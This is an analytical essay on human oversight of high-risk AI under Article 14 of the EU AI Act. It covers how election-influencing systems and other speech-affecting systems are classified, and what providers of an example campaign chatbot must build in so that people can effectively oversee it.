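# Human oversight of high-risk AI under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, and how it applies to freedom of expression

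## The AI Act, high-risk systems and freedom of expression

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules start to apply in stages. Riskier AI systems face stricter rules, and the strictest short of a ban apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or recognises faces at a distance. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use, to limit risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Freedom of expression is one of those rights, but much of the AI that shapes what people say and read is not classed as high-risk.

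### A product-safety law

The Act borrows its method from EU law on goods such as toys, lifts and medical devices. A manufacturer must meet certain requirements before the product goes on sale and document that it has done so. After that, public bodies called market surveillance authorities can inspect the product and order it off the market. Recital 46 of the Act applies the same idea to AI. High-risk systems should reach the EU market only if they "comply with certain mandatory requirements" (as reproduced in DATUREX's *AI Act*). Recitals are the numbered explanations before a regulation's articles, and they guide interpretation but impose no duties.

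Articles 8 to 15 contain those requirements. Before selling a system, the company that makes it must set up risk management, control the quality of its data, write technical documentation, build in automatic logs and prepare instructions for users. It must also make human oversight possible and ensure a suitable level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The system then goes through a conformity assessment, which the company often carries out itself. Annex III is the Act's closed list of high-risk uses. Recital 43 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, indicates that only biometric systems on that list can currently need an outside assessor. A company therefore assesses its own system if the system is meant to influence how people vote. Once a system is in use, the company must monitor it and the organisation using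 it must oversee it, among other duties.

This method suits physical harms better than unjustified restrictions on speech. An engineer can test in a laboratory whether a toy's paint is toxic. Whether a system has unjustifiably restricted someone's speech depends on who said what, in which setting, and on a legal weighing of interests that no laboratory test can reproduce. The Act nevertheless applies the same procedure to both kinds of harm.

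### Risk classes

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk. At the highest level, the Act bans nine practices, including social scoring, indiscriminate scraping of the internet or CCTV footage to build face-recognition databases and, since 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. High-risk systems are the second level, and companies may sell them if the systems meet the requirements above. Systems at the third level have only transparency duties. For example, users must be told that they are dealing with a chatbot, and synthetic images or text must carry a machine-readable mark. The Act leaves systems with minimal or no risk largely unregulated. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots.

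The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out two ways for a system to be high-risk. The first covers systems that are products under the product legislation listed in Annex I, or safety components of such products, where the product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment. The second covers uses listed in Annex III, which span eight areas, from biometrics to democratic processes.

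On either route, classification depends heavily on the system's *intended purpose*, meaning the use that the company states in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The same language model can be minimal-risk in a recipe app and high-risk in a product that sorts CVs. Under the draft guidelines, a system is high-risk if the company presents it as good for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the company's own examples and marketing promote them. The company classifies the system itself, under the supervision of the market surveillance authorities.

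### Provider and deployer

The Act divides most of its duties between two roles. The *provider* develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The *deployer* is a person or body that uses the system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A firm that sells face-recognition software is a provider, and the police force that runs it is a deployer. An organisation that builds a system for its own use is both a provider and a deployer. Someone who uses a chatbot at home for personal purposes is neither.

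The European Commission explains in the draft guidelines that, under Article 25(1), a deployer or other third party can also take on the provider's obligations if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The last of these would plausibly apply to a political consultancy that turned a general chatbot into a tool for swaying voters directly, and the consultancy would then have to meet all of Article 14's requirements for providers.

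### Article 14 and automation bias

The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text as consolidated on 27 July 2026, says that providers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. The oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended or misuse it in reasonably foreseeable ways. How much oversight is enough depends on the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider may build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The *overseer*, the person the deployer assigns to this task, must be able to understand the system, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. For systems that identify people remotely from faces or other bodily data, at least two people must separately confirm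 a match before the deployer acts on it, subject to exceptions.

Article 14(4)(b) also addresses *automation bias*, the possible tendency of overseers to fall into "automatically relying or over-relying on the output" of a high-risk system. It emphasises systems that supply information or recommendations for a human decision, because the person who formally decides may in practice just agree with the system. The provider must supply the system in such a way that overseers can remain aware of this tendency, "as appropriate and proportionate". The provision does not require anyone to show that overseers resist it.

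### Freedom of expression in EU law

Article 11 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union gives everyone the right to freedom of expression, which includes holding opinions and receiving and imparting information and ideas without interference by public authority and regardless of frontiers. It also requires respect for the freedom and pluralism of the media. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty of the Council of Europe that binds every EU member state, protects the same freedom in similar terms. It allows restrictions that are prescribed by law and necessary in a democratic society for aims such as public safety or the rights of others. Where a Charter right corresponds to a Convention right, Article 52(3) of the Charter gives it the same meaning and scope, although EU law may provide more extensive protection.

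Freedom of expression covers readers as well as speakers. A system that hides lawful posts affects the people who would have seen them, and a system that identifies demonstrators can affect what people dare to say in public.

Expression is not an absolute right, and Article 52(1) of the Charter contains the test for limiting it:

1. A law must provide for the limitation.
2. The limitation must respect the essence of the right, so it may not hollow the right out altogether.
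3. It must genuinely serve an objective of general interest that the EU recognises, or the need to protect the rights and freedoms of others.
4. It must be proportionate, which includes being necessary: a milder measure that would work as well rules out a harsher one.

Recital 14 of the Digital Omnibus shows the detail needed to apply the test. It concerns the new ban on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, which the European Parliament and Council accept interferes with freedom of expression. The ban has a legal basis because it is set out in a regulation. Its aims include protecting other people's dignity and private life and the rights of children. On proportionality, the legislators point to the narrow scope of the ban on intimate images. It covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people who have not consented, and only where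 the AI increases nudity or explicitness. Where a system was not meant to make such images, its provider need only take "reasonable and adequate" precautions. The legislators conclude that the ban preserves the essence of the right, but they are assessing their own law and a court could disagree.

The Charter binds the EU's institutions, and the member states when they implement EU law. It does not generally impose duties on private companies. Article 14 of the AI Act partly fills this gap by requiring providers, most of them private, to design high-risk systems to protect fundamental rights.

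Article 14(2) refers to "fundamental rights" without singling any out. Recital 48, as reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 48* page, lists "freedom of expression and information" among the Charter rights that matter when classifying a system as high-risk, along with freedom of assembly and of association. Recital 7 adds that the common rules for high-risk systems should be consistent with the Charter. Together, these passages leave little room to argue that an overseer may ignore risks to speech. However, they do not widen the class of systems that need an overseer. A system outside the two routes to high-risk classification stays outside however strongly it affects public debate, unless the Commission uses its power to add a use to Annex III.

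The legal scholar Pavlidis argues that fundamental rights are more than aspirations in the Act and work as "legal thresholds and procedural triggers". That seems right for classification but less clear for Article 14. The article contains no measure of how much risk to a right is acceptable, and the abilities it lists concern the machine and the overseer's reliance on it: understanding the system, staying aware of automation bias, reading the output, overriding it, and stopping the system. An overseer could have all of these abilities and still not recognise an unjustified limit on speech.

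### When the rules start to apply

Article 14 does not yet bind anyone. The high-risk rules for Annex III systems were to apply from 2 August 2026, and the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July, six days before that date, and moved it. The reasons, according to recital 40, were that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amended dates are these:

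| High-risk system | Before the Omnibus | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems embedded in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 | By 2 August 2030 |
| Older components of the EU's large-scale IT systems (Annex X) | By 31 December 2030 | By 31 December 2030 |

Most other older systems have no compliance deadline. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of a high-risk system that was on the market before the high-risk rules start to apply only if its design changes significantly after that date. Recital 39 of the Omnibus extends this to whole product lines. If a provider lawfully sold one unit of a given type and model before the cut-off, it may keep selling more units with no additional obligations, as long as the design stays the same. Because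 postponing the rules also moved the cut-off, systems launched in the extra months are also exempt from Article 14 until their design changes significantly. For software that changes every few weeks, whether Article 14 applies will depend largely on which changes count as significant.

The August 2030 deadline for public authorities is best read as covering only high-risk systems already on the market, which must comply by then even if nobody alters them. It does not give a police force extra time for a newly developed Annex III system bought in 2028. The law firm Cooley (2026) lists 2030 as a new deadline, moved from 2 August 2026, for high-risk systems intended for public authorities in general, but the text does not support this. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 111* page prints the old and new wording together, and both versions put the 2030 date in the paragraph on systems already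 on the market, after the words "In any case".

### Who decides what Article 14 means

"Effectively overseen" is a vague phrase, and the sources that interpret it differ in legal weight. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the European Commission acknowledges in its draft guidelines. The Court rules when a case reaches it, typically because a national court has referred a question, and that may be years after a duty starts to apply.

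Harmonised standards matter more in practice for a provider who has to build a system before then. European standards bodies write these technical standards at the Commission's request, and the Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal if its review is favourable. Under Article 40(1), reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, a system that follows the standard is presumed to meet the Act's requirements to the extent that the standard covers them. A standard cannot change what Article 14 means, but the presumption shifts the burden of proof. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a public authority that doubts the system must disprove conformity.

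No harmonised standard for human oversight was in place by October 2026. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated on 21 October 2026, lists only one published harmonised standard, on quality management. The others are still being developed. The oversight standard is a draft, prEN 18229-3, whose public enquiry ran until 7 October, according to the German standards institute's listing (DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). The draft is not specific to any sector, so it probably doesn't cover the particular problems of speech in much depth.

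A non-governmental organisation complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, that private bodies were drafting these far-reaching standards without enough transparency or inclusiveness. The European Ombudsman (2026) found no maladministration in a decision of 25 November 2026, but two days later published a request titled *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The complaint is especially strong for Article 14, because a committee's technical choices would help determine how much protection a fundamental right receives.

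Commission guidelines rank lowest and bind neither courts nor companies, though the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that national market surveillance authorities are expected to follow those on classification. Amended Article 99 requires member states to take Commission guidelines into account when they set and enforce penalties, so ignoring them is risky for providers. The May 2026 draft covers only which systems are high-risk. Article 96 requires separate guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, which include the oversight duty in Article 14.

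## Which systems that affect speech are high-risk

Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, so a provider must classify its system to know whether it has to design for oversight. The most detailed guidance is in the draft guidelines on classification that the European Commission published on 19 May 2026. Businesses could suggest changes until 23 July, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's briefing *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). No final version had appeared by early December 2026, so the draft's examples could still change.

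### Intended purpose and the closed list

A provider first checks that its software counts as AI. Under Article 3(1), an AI system infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or recommendations. The provider then compares the system's intended purpose with the uses in Annex III. The European Commission stresses that the system must match a specific use listed in the annex, not just fall within one of its eight areas. Ballot-counting software relates to democratic processes, but no entry mentions counting votes, so a tool that only scans and tallies ballots is not high-risk.

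The provider must make this comparison before it sells the system or puts it into service. Whether a system is high-risk does not depend on how many people it reaches, so a voting guide with 500 users can be high-risk while a news feed with 100 million readers is not.

### The Article 6(3) exemptions

Even if a system matches a listed use, Article 6(3) lets the provider exempt it if it is intended to do one of four limited jobs:

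1. Perform a narrow procedural task, such as turning scanned documents into text or finding duplicates.
2. Improve the result of something a person has already finished, such as a drafted text.
3. Detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, such as inconsistencies in a teacher's grading. The system must not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
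4. Prepare for an assessment, for example by indexing or searching files.

A system needs to meet only one of the four exemptions, and the provider does not have to prove separately that it is harmless. However, the European Commission reads the exemptions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. Software that scores, ranks or labels material as "useful" or "less useful" is unlikely to count as procedural. Software that recommends an outcome in a particular case does more than prepare for a decision. The draft exempts a tool that checks the tone of existing campaign texts and suggests rewording, but a tool that turned those texts into a substantially different message would probably lose the exemption.

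If a provider splits a product into modules that together influence decisions in a listed use, the draft still treats them as one system, even if some modules would qualify for an exemption on their own.

A listed system that profiles people cannot be exempted. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as their interests, reliability, behaviour or movements. Predicting which party people will support from their browsing history would be profiling, while sorting them by age may not be. The exemption is lost even if the person profiled is not the person the decision is about. In one of the draft's examples, a system that looks for odd patterns in a company's hiring decisions loses the exemption because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. This exclusion matters for political speech because software that tailors a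 message to a voter usually has to estimate what that voter thinks.

The provider decides whether an exemption applies. It must record its reasons before the system goes on sale and register the system in an EU database. The Digital Omnibus kept this registration duty but reduced the information required, according to *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a briefing by the law firm Steptoe. Market surveillance authorities can review the classification, order corrections and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

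This rule does not require a provider to register a system that it concludes never matched Annex III. For campaign software, the result is odd. The tone checker must be registered because it matches a listed use and is exempt, while a tool that writes slogans from scratch need not be, since it falls outside that use under the draft.

### Why a human reviewer does not change the class

Under paragraph 70 of the draft, a provider cannot avoid the high-risk rules by promising that a person will check every output. Classification depends on the system's purpose, which human review does not change. For example, software that tells voters which party suits them has the same purpose whether or not an employee approves each recommendation.

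The European Commission adds that the human oversight requirement follows from high-risk status. If oversight also removed that status, a provider could add a reviewer and escape the rules on data quality, logging and accuracy, as well as Article 14's own rules on the quality of oversight. Automation bias could then lead the reviewer to agree with the system nearly every time, leaving its influence on the decision almost intact.

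Under paragraph 71, the division of work between people and the system can help show that the system's task is procedural or preparatory, or that it only improves finished work. A style checker run on a leaflet that an editor has written determines little of the content, whereas software that writes the leaflet for an editor to approve determines most of it. A provider may therefore cite human involvement as evidence of what the system does, but cannot obtain an exemption "simply by adding" a requirement for it.

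### Systems intended to influence votes

Of the entries in Annex III, point 8(b) deals most directly with political speech. It covers AI systems intended to influence the result of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one. It excludes systems whose output people are not directly exposed to, such as software for organising a campaign. The aim, according to Recital 62, is to protect the right to vote from undue outside interference, and to protect democracy and the rule of law.

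The European Commission derives two conditions from this wording. The first is that the system must be intended to influence elections. It must be "directed towards electoral influence", not just "incidentally capable of it". A system meant to persuade voters is therefore high-risk even if it has no effect, while one that shifts many votes by accident is not. The customer can be a party, an advocacy group or anyone else. Media outlets will often fall outside the entry, but perhaps not if they are run by a party, are affiliated with a campaign or offer a voting advice tool.

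A weakness of the intention test is that it relies on the provider's own materials, and a provider that secretly slants a chatbot towards one party is unlikely to write that down. According to the draft, other EU laws deal with election manipulation, while the high-risk rules make legitimate systems safer. This division is reasonable, but it means that a campaign supplier that openly advertises persuasion is the easiest to classify as high-risk.

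*Voting behaviour* covers whether people vote, whom they vote for, and whether they deliberately cast a blank or invalid ballot. A chatbot built to discourage a rival's supporters from voting would therefore be high-risk even if it never named a candidate. On a literal reading, a non-partisan chatbot built to raise turnout would also be high-risk, since the draft refers to an intended effect on "choice or turnout". The draft excludes chatbots that neutrally explain when and where to vote, but does not explain how to distinguish information from encouragement.

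The system must also have a link to a European, national, regional or local election or referendum. A chatbot that argues for a tax reform when no vote is near may lack that link, although the draft's high-risk examples include a chatbot that persuades voters to support "a candidate or policy". In the draft, "outcome" covers more than voting behaviour and includes redrawing constituency boundaries.

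That last example is hard to fit with the second condition, that people must be directly exposed to the system's output. Voters are affected by the new boundaries, but they may never deal with the software that drew them.

### Six kinds of system

The European Commission also lists worked examples on its AI Act help site. For the systems most relevant to political speech, the draft and the site lead to these results:

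| System | High-risk? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Political ad targeting | Yes | It is meant to sway the voters who see the ads |
| Persuasion chatbot for political actors | Yes | It is meant to win support in conversation with voters |
| Voter advice application | Yes, if it is an AI system | It recommends parties or candidates to individuals |
| Slogan generator | No | It helps a party prepare material that the party reviews and delivers |
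| Neutral election-information chatbot | No | It explains voting without favouring anyone |
| General recommender system | No | Any political influence is incidental |

*Political ad targeting* can involve specialised recommender systems that select which voters see which advertisement. These systems often profile people, which rules out the Article 6(3) exemptions. High-risk status does not make the targeting lawful, and the EU's Political Advertising Regulation separately limits how campaigns may target people.

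*Persuasion chatbots* are the simplest case. When a party uses one to win voters' support for its candidate, the system's stated purpose is to influence an election, and voters read its output directly.

*Voter advice applications* ask people about political issues and show them the party or candidate that matches best. The draft classes them as high-risk because personal recommendations can steer people towards a party and change how close they feel to it. The classification covers even an impartial publisher that only wants to help people choose, so "intended to influence" is broader here than its ordinary meaning suggests. However, a fixed questionnaire with fixed scoring is not an AI system, so it would not need human oversight under Article 14, even if it asked the same questions and recommended the same party as a guide that uses AI.

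The draft excludes slogan generators because they help prepare campaign material and are not intended to influence the outcome of an election, but campaign slogans are written to win votes. A better argument for excluding these tools is that voters are not directly exposed to them, because voters see only what the party decides to publish.

On that argument, having a person between the system and the public does affect classification. This is compatible with paragraph 70, because point 8(b) includes direct exposure in its definition of the listed use, whereas adding a reviewer to a listed use does not change its purpose. But the distinction could be easy to exploit. Suppose a party employee approves 10,000 individually tailored messages with one click. The party has formally reviewed and delivered them, but voters are reading text that no one at the party has read. The draft does not set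 a minimum amount of review. If the same product also picks the recipients and sends the messages, the rule on combined systems should make the whole product high-risk.

Neutral election chatbots are not classed as high-risk when they provide facts such as voting times and polling places on behalf of election authorities. General recommender systems are also not classed as high-risk, even though the European Commission accepts that they can influence political opinions in practice.

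### General-purpose chatbots

Under the draft, general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude stay outside point 8(b) if they have "sufficient safeguards" against use for influencing elections. For example, they could tell users clearly that they cannot give voting advice, or provide only neutral facts about procedures, parties and candidates. Together with the draft's rule on systems marketed for almost any use, this suggests that a general chatbot could be high-risk if it recommends a party.

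The European Partnership for Democracy, a network of organisations that support democracy, reads the draft the same way. Its *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026) welcomes the result but objects that the rule is "somewhat buried in the drafting". The network asks the Commission to spell out when general chatbots are covered and which safeguards would exclude them. Providers need to know this too, because a chatbot may refuse to give voting advice when asked directly and then give it when a user rephrases the question. The draft does not indicate how often a safeguard may fail and still be sufficient.

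Neutral answers can also be wrong, and a wrong polling place or deadline can stop someone from voting. Turnout is part of voting behaviour, but a provider that wants its chatbot to give correct, neutral information does not intend to influence it, so the mistakes do not make the system high-risk. Point 8(b) depends on purpose and contains no accuracy threshold, so the argument that a chatbot loses the exclusion for "factual" information if it is often wrong seems weak.

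Persuasion is a different risk. The European Partnership for Democracy cites growing evidence that chatbots can influence how people vote and form opinions, which makes it more important to decide which safeguards are sufficient.

### Recommender systems and the dropped proposal

The European Parliament's negotiating position of June 2023 would have added to the high-risk list the recommender systems that very large social media platforms use to suggest users' posts and videos. Very large platforms are those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which the Commission designates under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The same amendments contained the entry on influencing elections. Of the two entries, only the one on elections remained after negotiations with the member states.

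The most likely reason is overlap with the DSA, which already required these platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections and fundamental rights. The draft guidelines follow similar reasoning. The European Commission describes the two laws as complementary and notes that AI systems within very large platforms remain subject to the DSA's transparency and risk-management duties. Those duties do not replace Article 14, because a platform can assess the risks of its feed without enabling any particular person to understand and override the ranking. But it is unclear how an overseer would have used that ability. Nobody can check billions of individual rankings, so an overseer would have had to watch for patterns and change the system's settings.

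The current dispute is about recommender and moderation systems specifically tuned to prioritise, suppress or amplify electoral content. The European Partnership for Democracy wants the Commission to create a separate high-risk category for these systems, but does not ask it to include every recommender system. The draft already covers specialised recommender systems for political advertising, but ordinary posts about a candidate can reach far more people than the candidate's advertisements.

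The Partnership has the better argument where a platform deliberately promotes one side, since that comes close to meeting the draft's own intention test. The Partnership's wording would also cover a platform that demotes false claims about voting procedures before an election. The platform might reply that it is protecting the vote, not trying to influence it. There is still a good free-expression case for human oversight of that system, because it suppresses political speech when such speech matters most.

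A second criticism concerns voter analytics of the kind associated with Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that used Facebook data to profile voters. The draft guidelines exclude systems that research agencies use only to inform people, and tools that predict which past donors will give again. The European Partnership for Democracy argues that voter analysis should be high-risk if it feeds directly into targeting or other contact with voters. But the Act itself excludes systems whose output people do not directly see, and non-binding guidelines cannot change that. Where the analysis and the advertising tool form one product, the rule on combined systems already gives the Partnership most of what it wants. A campaign that buys the two tools from different companies and connects them itself is a harder case.

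The Partnership also proposes explicitly excluding systems that detect cyberattacks on election infrastructure and systems that maintain or verify lists of eligible voters. Neither type of system is meant to influence votes, although the Partnership acknowledges that mistakes in voter lists could indirectly affect who takes part.

Overall, the European Partnership for Democracy considers the draft a step forward, with a much broader scope than it expected. It had earlier concluded that the intention requirement would make it very difficult to classify any election-related AI as high-risk. The Commission says it did not go further because the list should remain targeted and proportionate, and because political persuasion is legitimate if it complies with the law.

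### Ordinary content moderation

No entry in Annex III covers software that removes, demotes or labels posts under a platform's rules. The law enforcement entries extend to companies that act on behalf of the police, but the European Commission's draft guidance limits this to companies that an authority has delegated work to or asked for support in specific cases. A company that acts voluntarily or to meet its own legal obligations acts on its own behalf. The draft's example is an accounting firm that looks for money laundering because the law requires it to. By the same reasoning, a platform that deletes illegal posts to meet a legal obligation does not act on behalf of the police.

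The biometric entries do not cover automated text filters either, because analysing the tone or sentiment of typed text involves no biometric data. A filter can therefore delete thousands of lawful posts without coming under Article 14. Any duty to have a person review those deletions must come from other laws, mainly the DSA.

The Commission could change part of this without new legislation. It reviews the Annex III list every year and can add uses through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that Parliament or the Council can block. Article 7 allows it to add only uses within the eight existing areas, and only if their risks are at least as great as those of the uses already listed. Recommender systems that shape election debate could plausibly fit under democratic processes, but a filter for insults or nudity would be much harder to place. The Commission can also remove uses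 or change the conditions for exemption.

For now, the European Commission is working on elections through platform law. On 10 November 2026 it published *Commission invites views on draft revised election guidelines under Digital Services Act*, which proposed measures to make recommender systems on very large platforms safer and to address generative AI. The consultation closed on 23 November.

### Other listed uses that can chill speech

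Some Annex III systems can discourage people from speaking even though they don't select or remove content. Remote biometric identification is the clearest example, and the European Commission cites its possible "chilling effect" on expression and assembly as one reason for classing it as high-risk. Police profiling during criminal investigations, under point 6(e), may have a similar effect if people fear that their posts or contacts will count against them. Emotion recognition is also high-risk where the Act does not ban it, and people may speak less freely if they think software is analysing their faces or voices.

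Point 3(d) covers software that watches students for prohibited behaviour during tests. This software has a weaker connection with speech because students are normally silent in exams. The risk to speech is greater when a student takes the exam at home and the software records the room, including books, posters or conversations that reveal political or religious views.

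## What providers must build into the system

The first four paragraphs of Article 14 set out, in general terms, what a provider must build into a high-risk system before anyone uses it. Suppose a company sells political parties a chatbot that argues for their candidates, and one party puts it on its website for a national election. The chatbot is high-risk and holds 20,000 conversations a day, an average of about 14 new ones a minute.

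### "Effectively overseen"

The duty in Article 14(1) to make effective oversight possible extends to the system's interface. Under the European Commission's consolidated text, the design must include "appropriate human-machine interface tools". If the party never looks at the chatbot's control panel, that is the party's failure, but the provider has failed if a diligent person at the panel could not have noticed that the chatbot was giving out a wrong election date.

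The Act does not define "effectively". Melanie Fink, a scholar of European law at Leiden University, interprets the word in a chapter on Article 14 in a commentary that Hart published in May 2026. According to the university's summary of the chapter, *Human in the loop*, Fink organises the requirements around three markers: the overseer's authority, comprehension of the system, and working environment. The abilities listed in Article 14(4) fit this scheme fairly well. Overriding and stopping the system fall under authority, while understanding it and interpreting its output fall under comprehension. Automation bias depends heavily on environment, because a tired person with a long queue is more likely to accept the system's output.

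A provider controls only part of each marker. For example, it can build a stop button, but only the party can permit an employee to press it in the last week of a campaign.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts a stricter definition from earlier research, under which overseers are effective only if they have causal power, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. The last condition is hard to meet for a campaign chatbot, because its overseer will probably work for the party and want the chatbot to win votes. They may therefore be slow to stop a misleading reply that helps the party. No interface can remove this conflict of interest, but a log that the overseer cannot edit would at least make the delay visible afterwards.

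There is also disagreement about how directly the overseer should take part in decisions. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) distinguishes people *in the loop*, who take part in each decision, from people *on the loop*, who watch a running system and intervene when necessary. It places Article 14's overseers on the loop and argues that good supervision of this kind can protect people better than an employee who approves every output without thinking.

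In a non-binding guide for companies, Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA, 2025) usually recommends that a person validate each action of a high-risk system, even when there are many, because harm to fundamental rights may be hard to reverse. In the guide's two running examples, an insulin pump and a system for awarding social aid, a doctor or official has time to check each proposal. But with the campaign chatbot, at ten replies per conversation, someone would have to approve 200,000 replies a day while voters waited for each one.

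Article 14 does not prescribe either arrangement. For the chatbot, supervision on the loop seems the only workable default, but the provider could require a person to approve a few kinds of reply in advance, such as a new answer about how to vote by post. AESIA's concern about irreversible harm applies most strongly to such answers, since a voter who misses the deadline cannot vote later.

### Risks that remain after other measures

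Article 14(2) directs oversight particularly at risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. Oversight is therefore mainly a backstop. The other requirements include risk management under Article 9, and the text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page puts the provider's measures in an order:

1. Eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible.
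2. Where appropriate, add controls for risks that the design cannot eliminate.
3. Give deployers the necessary information and, where appropriate, training.

The risk left over from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must be "judged to be acceptable". The provider makes that judgement first, and a market surveillance authority may question it later.

For example, the chatbot might give a voter the wrong election date. The provider can have the software insert the date from an official list instead of letting the language model write it, and add a filter that blocks any reply containing a different date. The overseer then deals with errors that neither measure catches, such as sending a voter to a polling station that moved overnight. The provider should build in these safeguards first, rather than let the model write dates freely and rely on party staff to spot mistakes. Fink similarly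 warns that a human in the loop should not become an excuse to weaken other safeguards.

Before selling the system, the provider must also test it against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance. A threshold for wrong dates is manageable. If the provider tolerates one wrong date in 10,000 conversations, the party should expect about two a day. A threshold for replies that mislead voters about an opponent is much harder to set, because people will disagree about which replies are misleading. CEN released *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft standard on this part of the work, for comment in May 2026.

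Article 9(3) limits the provider's task to risks that it can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. That mostly excludes a party's decision to run a dishonest campaign, but it includes foreseeable misuse of the chatbot. A local branch might edit the chatbot's instructions to discourage a rival's supporters from voting, or opponents might prompt it to produce an offensive reply for a screenshot. Article 9(2) is oddly drafted because it requires the provider to evaluate the risks of such misuse, but ties the measures it must adopt to risks that arise when people use the system as intended. Article 14(2) expressly covers both intended use and foreseeable misuse, so the control panel should show, for example, who changed the chatbot's instructions and when.

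Providers must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18. This matters for this chatbot in places such as Austria, where 16-year-olds can vote.

### Measures built in and measures left to the deployer

Under Article 14(3), the provider must use "either one or both" of two kinds of oversight measure: those built into the system, when technically feasible, and those left to the deployer. In practice, Article 14(1) prevents a provider from relying only on the manual, even though Article 14(3) read alone would allow it. A manual cannot make up for a chatbot that has no way to show conversations or stop replies.

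Under *Recital 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), systems should, where appropriate, have built-in operational constraints that they cannot override, and should respond to the human operator. They should also help the overseer decide "if, when and how to intervene". For a chatbot built on a language model, an instruction such as "never discuss polling dates" is a weak constraint, because users can sometimes get the model to ignore it. A separate filter that checks every reply before the voter sees it comes closer to meeting the recital, because the model has no control over the filter.

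The provider must describe in the instructions for use any oversight measures it leaves to the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 13* page lists what those instructions must contain, including the oversight measures, the accuracy the deployer can expect, known circumstances that may create risks and, where relevant, how to collect and read the logs. The chatbot's provider might tell the party to have someone on duty whenever the chatbot is running, to review a daily sample of conversations and to check the official voting information each morning. The party is responsible for determining how many people this takes and what training they need.

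The instructions must be "concise, complete, correct and clear", which is hard to achieve all at once. A 200-page manual may be complete and still leave an overseer unable to find the page on stopping the system. The provider must also consider the knowledge and training it can expect of the deployer, so a product for parties with volunteer staff needs a simpler panel than one for a bank.

### "As appropriate and proportionate"

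Article 14(4) lists five things the provider must enable the overseer to do, from understanding the system to stopping it. The provider must enable each of them "as appropriate and proportionate".

The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" in Article 14(4) is better read as letting providers adjust how they supply each ability than as letting them leave out abilities that are expensive to build. Article 14(1) requires effective oversight without any such qualification, and a system that nobody could stop would rarely meet that requirement. Article 14(3) lists the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use as factors, but not the provider's budget. A court might still consider cost, since proportionality in EU law usually involves weighing burdens against benefits, but a high cost would not make a serious risk acceptable.

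On this reading, the provider must give the overseer a realistic way to find serious errors among the chatbot's 20,000 conversations, but need not let the overseer read every reply before it goes out. The chatbot's autonomy makes the provider's duty more demanding, because it addresses voters without anyone approving its words.

Some of the individual points are also softly worded. Overseers must be able to understand the system's "relevant" capacities, "duly" monitor it, and remain aware of a "possible" tendency to over-rely on it. The points on overriding and stopping the system are firmer, and a provider will find it harder to argue that partial compliance is enough.

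### Understanding and monitoring the chatbot

Point (a) requires that overseers can understand what the system does well and badly, and can monitor it for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. AESIA recommends presenting this information in language suited to each person's job. In its social aid example, the officials who award aid see how accurate the predictions have been and whether similar families receive similar treatment, while technicians see the same information in technical form.

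The overseer would need to know, for instance, that the chatbot handles the party's own manifesto well but often misstates rival parties' positions, or that it makes more mistakes in a minority language. The panel should also show how many conversations currently concern each topic, how often the filter blocks a reply, which replies voters complain about, and whether any of these figures jumped after a software update.

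Reading a random sample is useful but won't find rare errors quickly. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 contains a serious error, or 20 a day. An overseer who reads 200 random conversations has only about an 18% chance of seeing at least one of these errors. For a 95% chance, the overseer would have to read nearly 2,800. The panel therefore needs to direct the overseer to conversations more likely to go wrong, such as those about voting procedures or named opponents.

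If the alerting software wrongly flags 2% of harmless conversations, the overseer gets about 400 false alarms a day, or one every three and a half minutes around the clock. The provider can group similar alerts and put the most urgent first, but it still has to decide how many errors the software may miss to keep the list short enough for a person to work through.

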